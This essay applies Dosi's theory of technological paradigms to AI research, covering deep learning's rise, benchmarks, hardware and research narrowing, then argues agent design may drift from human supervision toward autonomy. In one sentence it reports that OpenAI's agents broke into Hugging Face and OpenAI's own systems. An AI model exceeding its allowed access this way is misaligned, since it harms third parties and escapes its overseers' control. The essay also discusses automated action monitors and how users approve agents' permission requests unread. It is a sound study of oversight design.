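Historians had to use interviews and surviving files to work out why machine-tool makers dropped record-playback. AI researchers leave a much fuller record, in patents, papers and public test scores, so economists and sociologists can look for a paradigm while the field is still changing.

In *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues use Dosi's terms to ask whether AI is a new paradigm or a continuation of the computing paradigm that began half a century ago. They describe their data in an earlier version, *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (2024). They searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for terms such as "neural network" and "speech recognition", and found 101,594 inventions that 23,915 companies, universities and other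 applicants filed between 2000 and 2016.

In earlier technological revolutions, the new techniques spread beyond the industries that started them, and young firms displaced old ones. Damioli and colleagues looked for signs of both:

| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents from core computing, electronics and telecoms industries | about 50% | about 35% |
| AI patents from other service industries, such as education and retail | about 12% | 36% |
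| AI patents from the 50 most prolific applicants | about 50% | below 30% |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of applicants and the next year's | about 0.3 | below 0.1 |

Applicants also filed 79% more patents outside AI in the three years after their first AI patent than in the three years before. This might mean AI helps firms invent other things. But there was no comparison group, and firms may have taken up AI because they were already expanding their research.

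The working paper concluded that AI "may indeed generate a paradigmatic shift". The published article adds that AI might instead be a major transformation within the computing paradigm, and this caution is reasonable given the data. The sample contains much that AI researchers would not call AI, because the search terms included "robot", "internet of things" and "holographic display". American applicants are also underrepresented. Although the share of the top 50 applicants fell, their output roughly tripled.

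The period the data cover is a bigger limitation. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Few firms can afford to train the largest models, so the trend towards smaller and younger firms may since have reversed. Patent counts also don't measure which methods inventors used. If a thousand new firms had all used the same kind of neural network, the figures would show more firms entering the field but miss the narrowing of its methods.

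### How deep learning took over

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. In the 2000s most computer-vision researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin.

ImageNet was an annual contest, begun in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the lowest error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the only deep learning entry, cut it to 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of a paradigm shift in machine learning.

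Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, compared the researchers who took up deep learning with scientists as Kuhn and Lakatos described them. These researchers treated ImageNet as a model success to repeat elsewhere. When deep learning did badly at logical or causal reasoning, they tried to improve the networks, though other methods were often better at those problems. If a network failed, they could blame a shortage of data or computing power. AlexNet's creators offered a heuristic when they wrote that their results should improve if they waited for faster chips and bigger datasets.

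All this fits Dosi's description of a paradigm well, including the performance criteria. Dotan and Milli point out that methods differ in how much they gain from extra data. Suppose method A misclassifies 20% of images after training on 20,000 examples and 18% after training on a million, while method B's error rate falls from 30% to 10%. A is better for a hospital with few scans, and B for a company with a billion photographs. If researchers judge methods mainly by contests with a million images, B will seem better in general.

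ImageNet had far more data than earlier contests. The 2010 edition had about 1.46 million images, while its better-established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four vision competitions with deep learning in 2011 and 2012, before AlexNet, but those wins influenced the field much less than AlexNet did. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size helps explain the difference. After 2012, researchers increasingly judged methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, and gave less weight to privacy, energy use and whether anyone could explain a model's answers.

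Dotan and Milli offer a conceptual argument with one case, which doesn't entirely support it. ImageNet's organisers had not designed the contest for neural networks, and entrants using other methods had the same large dataset and a two-year head start. The argument works better for the years after 2012, when people committed to deep learning were choosing the tests.

### Chips that suit one kind of idea

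Deep learning also needed suitable chips. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of connection strengths. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. An ordinary processor does only a few at once and loses time fetching numbers from memory. A graphics chip, or GPU, does thousands at once because it was designed for video games, which need similar arithmetic.

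In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the components of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the method did not win wide acceptance until the 2010s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

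Symbolic AI had a similar advantage earlier. Its researchers wrote explicit rules and logical statements, which were easy to express in LISP and Prolog, the languages AI students learned. Neural network researchers found those languages cumbersome and often had to write their own low-level code.

Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to track how an object's parts fit together. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported in 2019 that its operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and takes two or three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers.

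Hooker's essay includes no dataset, and she concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The history of neural networks shows that unsuitable hardware can delay an idea without preventing its eventual success. Researchers who would like to try capsule networks know about them but are put off by the cost, so this is not quite Dosi's exclusion effect. It is closer to the cost of leaving a familiar design, except that here chipmakers, rather than the researchers, hold the accumulated learning.

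*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware by writing software for promising chips before they are widely available, which helps create a market for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's worry to current language models. Chips tuned for transformers might lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing word by word.

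### Benchmarks and a single research culture

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark combines a prediction task, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Newer benchmarks for AI agents, which score work done without people, have a similar structure. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the money and authority to make such shared tests the norm in AI, which encouraged the shift from symbolic methods to machine learning. DARPA thus influenced what counted as better in AI, as the Air Force did with machine tools.

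Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace how benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning. By an epistemic monoculture they mean, roughly, a field that pursues knowledge in one way and by one standard. They credit ever-larger models with great achievements, but think the focus on them has kept AI from overcoming old problems with explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

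According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson found that several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep learning can raise reliably by using more data and computing power. If researchers need a record score to publish well, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

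In a 2021 study with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, Koch had already measured how concentrated benchmark use was, which he discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is zero if researchers use all datasets equally, and with ten datasets it reaches 0.9 if everyone uses the same one. They found that researchers working on the same task were increasingly concentrating on fewer datasets.

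Interviews are good evidence of why researchers choose safe projects. The timing of the decline is weaker evidence, because researchers would also have dropped the older methods after 2014 if deep learning had simply been better.

### Measuring the range of topics

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure narrowing directly. It cites Dosi and raises the worry that the field could be locked into an inferior design. The researchers identified the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) dating up to August 2020. An algorithm then grouped words that tended to occur together into 750 topics, of which they kept 557.

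They measured diversity in three ways. One was balance, or how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index also counts how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The third, Weitzman's measure, uses only the distances between topics. An invented field can illustrate how the measures differ. Its three topics are recognising photographs, translating text and proving theorems. The distance is 0.2 between the first two, and 0.9 between either of them and theorem proving. The topics' shares of papers change from 40%, 40% and 20% to 45%, 45% and 10%.

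| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (sum of squared shares) | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Weitzman diversity | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The first two measures register the decline of theorem proving, and Weitzman's does not, because somebody still works on it.

In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of identifying AI papers, a different topic algorithm and equal numbers of papers from each year. They found much the same pattern, and only some versions showed a decline. "Stagnated" therefore describes their result better than "narrowed".

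The rise after 2012 could still fit the idea of a paradigm, even though deep learning was taking over in those years. Dosi's theory is mainly about how engineers solve problems, and a field can use one method on a growing range of subjects. These topics include both methods, such as recurrent neural networks, and subjects, such as medical scans. If researchers on translation, speech and medical scans all switched to neural networks, the topics could stay just as diverse while the methods converged.

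Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision and computing infrastructure, and did relatively less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics. A further analysis of 188 organisations, which adjusted for how much each one published, was less conclusive. Companies were narrower in all twelve estimates for balance and the Rao-Stirling index, but nine were too imprecise to rule out no difference. Stanford, MIT and some other leading American universities also appeared to be among the narrowest organisations, so commercial pressure is probably not the whole explanation.

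### Has the pattern held?

More recent studies suggest that attention has become more concentrated since large language models took off. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on language models from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025 and finds that the ranking of topics changed abruptly at each of them after 2022. At one that specialises in language, papers on large language models rose from very few to about 445 in 2025. Neural machine translation, the previous leader, peaked around 2019. Work on narrower tasks, such as correcting grammar, stayed at a low and steady level while nearly all the growth went elsewhere, so its share of the total shrank.

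*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI into 150 topics and classes each as rising, stable or declining. Deep learning techniques are among those rising, and the study suggests that their dominance has overshadowed other topics, which is consistent with earlier findings of narrowing. It also finds that journal articles cover older subjects such as expert systems more than conference papers do, while conference papers focus more on robotics and deep learning. Studies that count only conference papers may therefore overstate how concentrated the field is.

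The shift extends beyond AI. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate the effect of a particular factor, have stagnated or grown more slowly than their fields.

None of these studies repeats Klinger and colleagues' measures, so they can't show whether diversity by that standard has fallen since 2020. The label "large language models" is also broad, covering papers on law, medicine, safety and translation that use the same tool but may address very different questions. Leading companies now publish few details of their largest models, so conference papers may miss alternatives the companies test in private.

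### Did it win because it worked?

The simplest explanation of the convergence is that deep learning solved problems other methods could not. Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a lot of stigma around the method and says it took striking results on a benchmark people understood to start changing minds. On this view, benchmarks helped end the exclusion of deep learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking, and a surprising one, because statisticians advise locking test data away and machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

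The critics have a good reply when the differences between methods are small. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work on the "benchmark lottery", which found that the ranking of two methods often depends more on the choice of test than on the methods. Random variation between training runs can also be larger than a reported improvement. But AlexNet's ten-point lead was too large to explain this way.

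Groups with different tests and favourite methods largely converged on deep learning separately, which suggests that it spread at least partly on merit and not only because alternatives were excluded. Speech recognition researchers had good results with deep learning before ImageNet 2012, and Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, after they had beaten its older system. Fashion and the peculiarities of one dataset do not easily explain this. Hooker's doubts in 2020 about the returns to ever-larger networks have also held up badly, since companies went on to build far more capable models partly by making them bigger.

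Another test is how well a neglected method does when it gets as much effort as the favourite. After 2020, many vision researchers moved from convolutional networks, the older design used in AlexNet, to transformers. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with amounts of computing comparable to those used for the best vision transformers, and the two did about equally well on ImageNet. The field seems to have moved further than the evidence justified. However, both designs are neural networks, and nobody has used that much computing to train a support vector machine, which is a different kind of method.

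Boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was among the methods that Koch and Peterson saw fade from AI research, yet it remained popular for making predictions from ordinary tables of data. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based methods still beat deep learning on tables of about 10,000 rows. In 2025 researchers in Freiburg published a transformer that beat boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. This fits the pattern Dotan and Milli described, in which researchers respond to a weakness of deep learning by improving it, and the improvement was real.

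### What happened to the alternatives

Researchers and companies have since seriously tried some of the approaches that critics feared the field would neglect. In 2025 Google demonstrated an experimental text-diffusion model, the start-up Inception Labs released a commercial one, and researchers in China trained one with eight billion parameters that performed about as well as a conventional model of similar size. Companies have also built large models that replace many of a transformer's layers with state-space layers, which need less memory for long texts. IBM did so in 2025 with its Granite 4.0 models.

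Symbolic methods came back in combination with neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in 2024, used a language model to suggest extra lines and points for a geometry problem and a symbolic program to work out the proof. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Large companies noticed these alternatives and paid to test them, which is evidence against a strict exclusion effect. But nearly all of the alternatives run well on GPUs and either contain a transformer or work alongside a language model. Directed technical change would predict the same choice, since a company that already owns the chips can test such designs cheaply. Ideas that required a sharper break from existing methods have received much less funding. Researchers were still testing capsule networks, Hooker's example, mostly on small image datasets when vision transformers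 arrived, and no leading laboratory appears to have trained one at the scale of a modern language model.

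## Is there an autonomy-centred paradigm in the design of AI agents?

Nearly every AI agent runs on a deep-learning model, so agent designers share a paradigm. They may also share a preference for autonomy-centred design, in which engineers aim mainly for an agent that completes as much as possible without a person, and judge it mainly by how much it does. The alternative is human-supervised design, in which a person can follow, steer, approve or stop the agent's work while it runs.

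The difficulty here is that a company's stated goals, measurements and products are not always consistent with one another. Hindsight is less of a problem than it is with valves or jet engines.

### The problem developers set themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

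Going from intern to researcher seems to mean finishing longer and vaguer tasks, as one would expect if engineers had chosen autonomy as their problem. But OpenAI also wants the researcher to work "under human supervision", and writes that people still set its research priorities and decide which systems to deploy. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), warns against taking its figures as a sign that the company intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

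OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher and tracks how often its agents succeed, but the September report sets no similar target for how well people can supervise the agents.

Supervision is also getting harder. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Nobody can follow 16 agents closely, so helping one person direct that many is a design problem too. The effort companies put into solving it would be better evidence of the field's direction than their mission statements.

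### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known performance criterion for agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

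METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses self-contained ones whose results a computer can check. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people needed one hour and four hours, for example, the task counts as a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

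p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
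| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.6. The curve then predicts about a 75% chance of success on a two-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one.

Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% reliability horizon doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%, although the intervals are too wide to draw firm conclusions from either change. Somebody has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% figure is a better guide to what a person could delegate to one.

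METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite that includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and puts the horizon of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. That account is third-hand, so it deserves less trust than the table.

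Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend does, however, depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR (2026) switched to a larger set.

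Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's task times are based on people, but people take no part in the agent's attempt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the test as an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. METR stresses that an eight-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, and does not mean that an agent can work alone for eight hours.

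### Rival companies and one unit of measurement

Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though critical, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's values. OpenAI now sorts its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

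The companies' figures are much lower than METR's. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to judge the result. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers know less about a task than someone who does that work every day, and so take longer. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

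Critics and rival companies disagree about how well agents perform, but they mostly describe progress in terms of the length of the tasks agents can complete. For Dosi's theory, this shared unit matters more than the size of their disagreement.

OpenAI also seems to have moved towards autonomy in how it counts success. In its September report, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, and in the previous six months researchers had done so in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report leads with tasks that agents complete "on their own". OpenAI estimates that between March and October the share of tasks completed this way rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour ones. The report still has a section on how people take part in the research.

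### How benchmarks treat a person's help

SWE-bench, for years the standard test of coding agents, gives an agent a bug report and a copy of the software. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check the result. The agent can't ask the person who reported the bug what they meant. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals grade a model's finished document by comparing it with a human expert's, but nobody helps the model while it writes.

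A criterion of this kind can rank agents in an order their users would reject. In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks. After each failed first attempt, a person spends five minutes giving a hint and the agent tries once more. The person then does the tasks the agent failed twice, which take an hour each.

| | Completes alone | Completes with at most one hint | Person's total time |
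|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 55 | about 49 hours |
| Agent B | 40 | 80 | 25 hours |

A benchmark that allows no help would rank A first, although B saves its user far more work. A team that followed the benchmark would have no reason to find out why B makes such good use of hints.

Some benchmarks do include a user. In τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, an agent handles customer-service requests from a second language model that plays the customer. The score depends on whether the agent leaves the simulated company's database in the right state. In a 2025 successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing a setting on a phone. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide the customer than when they could do everything themselves. In both tests the agent serves or instructs the user, who does not supervise it.

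The nearest thing to a count is a review by Kiana Jafari Meimandi and colleagues of 84 papers on evaluating agents from 2023 to 2025. They found technical measures in 83% of the papers, human-centred measures in 30%, and both in only 15%. Human-centred measures cover more than supervision, so the share of papers that tested how well a person could steer an agent was probably below 30%.

Company announcements show the same tendency. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI charted for its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. They include tests of science, coding and legal work, and one called Automation Bench. None of the names suggests a test of working with a person, though a name is weak evidence of how a test works.

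Researchers have built alternatives to autonomy-centred design. In Collaborative Gym, by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, a person and an agent share a workspace to plan a trip, analyse a table or write up related research. Either can act or send a message at any time. The scoring covers both the result and the process, including how evenly the person and the agent shared the initiative.

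In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson, also at Stanford, argued for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. In chess, a centaur is a human player who works with a computer. They think benchmarks direct research, and that testing people and AI jointly would move effort from replacing people towards making them more capable. It would also let researchers measure qualities such as interpretability directly, by seeing whether a person can use the AI's explanation.

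Time and money are serious obstacles to testing agents with people. METR's thousand or so runs per model should in theory take about a day, though broken equipment and manual checks usually stretch this to a week or two. A trial with people needs volunteers, training and a way to account for differences in skill, and a newer model may be out before it ends. Developers can therefore prefer solo benchmarks without holding any view about whether people should supervise agents. But large companies could afford trials with people if they wanted them.

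### Training on what a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. This is easiest when a computer can score the attempts, for example by running a program's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

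The heuristic that follows from this is to look for tasks that can be checked automatically and train on those. It suits work done without a person, because an agent that had to wait for someone's reply at each step could not practise the same job thousands of times overnight, and the replies would vary. Engineers who followed the heuristic would therefore make more progress on unsupervised work even if they had no preference for it, much as researchers whose chips suited matrix arithmetic made more progress on neural networks.

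METR's November results mostly fit this. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's figures fit less well. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, although a computer can test much of that code.

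Developers can work around the heuristic. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and engineers can train an agent with a simulated user. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Training towards a score can also produce a model that is unpleasant to work with. Thezvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an automatic grader would reward but poor at working out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback on it was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritise this in later releases. So OpenAI recognises a criterion besides finishing tasks, though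 it released the model before meeting it.

### Coding agents as the exemplar

A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again. Software is well suited to this because the tests are automatic and programmers keep old versions they can restore, whereas a sent email can't be undone in the same way.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public programming interface in early 2026. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. People who used Claude Code averaged 20 hours a week with it.

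Companies have begun to copy the design for other kinds of work. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which applies the approach of Claude Code to office files. Later that year it changed how Claude Code asks for permission, then extended the change to most of its other apps. Engineers who carry an exemplar from one job to another also carry over assumptions that suited the first. One assumption carried over from coding is that mistakes are usually easy to undo.

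Engineers who share this exemplar may still have different users in mind, since one person can approve every edit a coding agent makes while another leaves the same agent to work through a list of bugs overnight.

### What users allow and what companies ship

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's February study found that the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

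Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have changed from approving every step to watching and intervening, which is still human supervision. In data from Anthropic's programming interface, 73% of the agents' actions appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude made these classifications, which cover only one company's customers.

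Anthropic calls the difference between what its models can handle alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". The phrase implies that users' caution is a lag. Someone who started from human-supervised design could have described the same difference as the control users want to keep.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, many of them probably without reading. The company hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each person's requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

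The company was testing its own product, and people in a test environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But those faults alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment compared auto mode with one of the weakest forms of supervision. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to pay attention when a decision is worth making. Anthropic could have concluded that people should make fewer, larger decisions, and Claude Code still lets them review plans. But Anthropic's main remedy was to automate the approvals, which closely follows the heuristic of mechanisation.

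Users had already been moving toward more autonomy. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skipped permission checks, so for those users auto mode adds a safeguard. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Demand can explain much of this change, even if engineers share no blindness to alternatives.

Other products vary in how much they let people intervene during a task. Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents for the 2025 AI Agent Index and found that chat assistants mostly act and then wait for the user's next message, while agents that operate a web browser offer few chances to intervene once a task has begun. In Magentic-UI, a prototype Microsoft Research released in 2025, a person can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any point. Adobe uses auto mode,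 and its engineers receive finished changes to review. This lets them check the result but not steer the work while it runs.

Even at companies that build agents, most of the benefit so far has come from agents that help people. METR investigated AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found it progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR thought that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

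### Paradigm, trajectory or one goal among several?

Autonomy is not a paradigm of its own by the test Martinelli applied to telephone switches, because an engineer who moved from autonomy-centred to human-supervised agents would keep the same models, chips and most of the same training methods. The engineer would need to learn more about how people make decisions, but that is a much smaller change than moving from valves to semiconductor crystals.

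Autonomy can fairly be described as one goal among several in what companies say and sell. OpenAI promises supervision, Anthropic's customers still interrupt their agents, and Microsoft builds prototypes for shared control. But this is a poor description of what companies measure, because one criterion has far more influence than the others and rival companies have adopted the same unit of measurement.

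The move toward autonomy is best described as a trajectory within the deep-learning paradigm, though METR's upward trend in task length is weak evidence for this. The series goes back to models from 2019, before developers were building agents of today's kind. A more capable model would also complete longer tasks even if nobody cared about autonomy, and would probably be a better assistant too. Stronger evidence comes from choices that would differ depending on whether developers favoured autonomy or supervision, such as which tasks OpenAI includes in its headline figure and which step Anthropic automated first. There are only a few such choices so far, and most date from the past two years, a short period compared with the DC-3's trajectory.

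Developers can also still redirect effort quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI then paused some training and assigned more people to safety. Documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Some of that work may help people supervise agents, but some may produce more automatic monitors like the one in auto mode, which make unsupervised work safer and so give companies less reason to keep a person involved.

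## Could it steer design away from human-supervised systems?

Developers can still redirect their effort on agents, but a preference for autonomy might become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. In Dosi's terms, the process could run like this:

1. Developers judge agents mainly by how much they complete without a person, so they do little to improve how well a person can follow, steer or stop them.
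2. Experience, software tools and training methods accumulate around agents that work alone.
3. Human-supervised designs fall behind because few engineers have worked on them.
4. Developers and buyers compare the two kinds as they stand, conclude that supervision makes agents worse, and put still more effort into autonomy.

Everyone involved could measure carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, like the manager who compared a well-practised Design A with the first unit of Design B. But the argument fails if supervised designs are worse for reasons that more work wouldn't fix, and it is much weaker if progress on autonomy also improves supervised designs.

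### Writers with similar worries

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate what people already do, and too little to help them do new things. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers like to replace one task at a time because they can easily test the machine against the worker. US taxes also favour machines, since the top federal rate in 2021 was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. The trap is that workers whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power they would need to change the arrangement.

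Brynjolfsson doesn't use Dosi's idea, and everyone in his account can see the alternatives. He also asks whether AI replaces people, which is slightly different from whether people supervise it. An agent that searches the scientific literature overnight, for example, works unsupervised but may help a chemist do something new.

Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) cites Dosi's 1982 article among the works on how an industry can get stuck with an inferior paradigm. He lists several reasons why markets may push invention in the wrong direction, one of which comes close to a shared paradigm in Dosi's sense. He suggests that many AI researchers most admire advances that match human performance, and this draws work towards automation and away from tools that complement people.

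Acemoglu leaves that reason out of his calculations because he thinks it is hard to judge objectively whether an untried paradigm would do better or whether researchers are following a "fad". He calculates the effects of differences in profit margins and of costs that fall on outsiders. Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, and the worker would produce only $20 an hour in their next best job. If a machine does the work for $25, the firm saves $5 an hour, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $25 to free labour worth $20. The firm has overlooked nothing, and a tax or subsidy could change its decision. As in his work on clean and dirty technologies, even a temporary distortion could have lasting effects.

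In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control people give up, from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs its own code. They conclude that risks to people rise with autonomy and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They call agents an "emerging paradigm", but only in the everyday sense of a new approach. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, some with a person approving every step, so a system's rank doesn't determine how well people supervise it.

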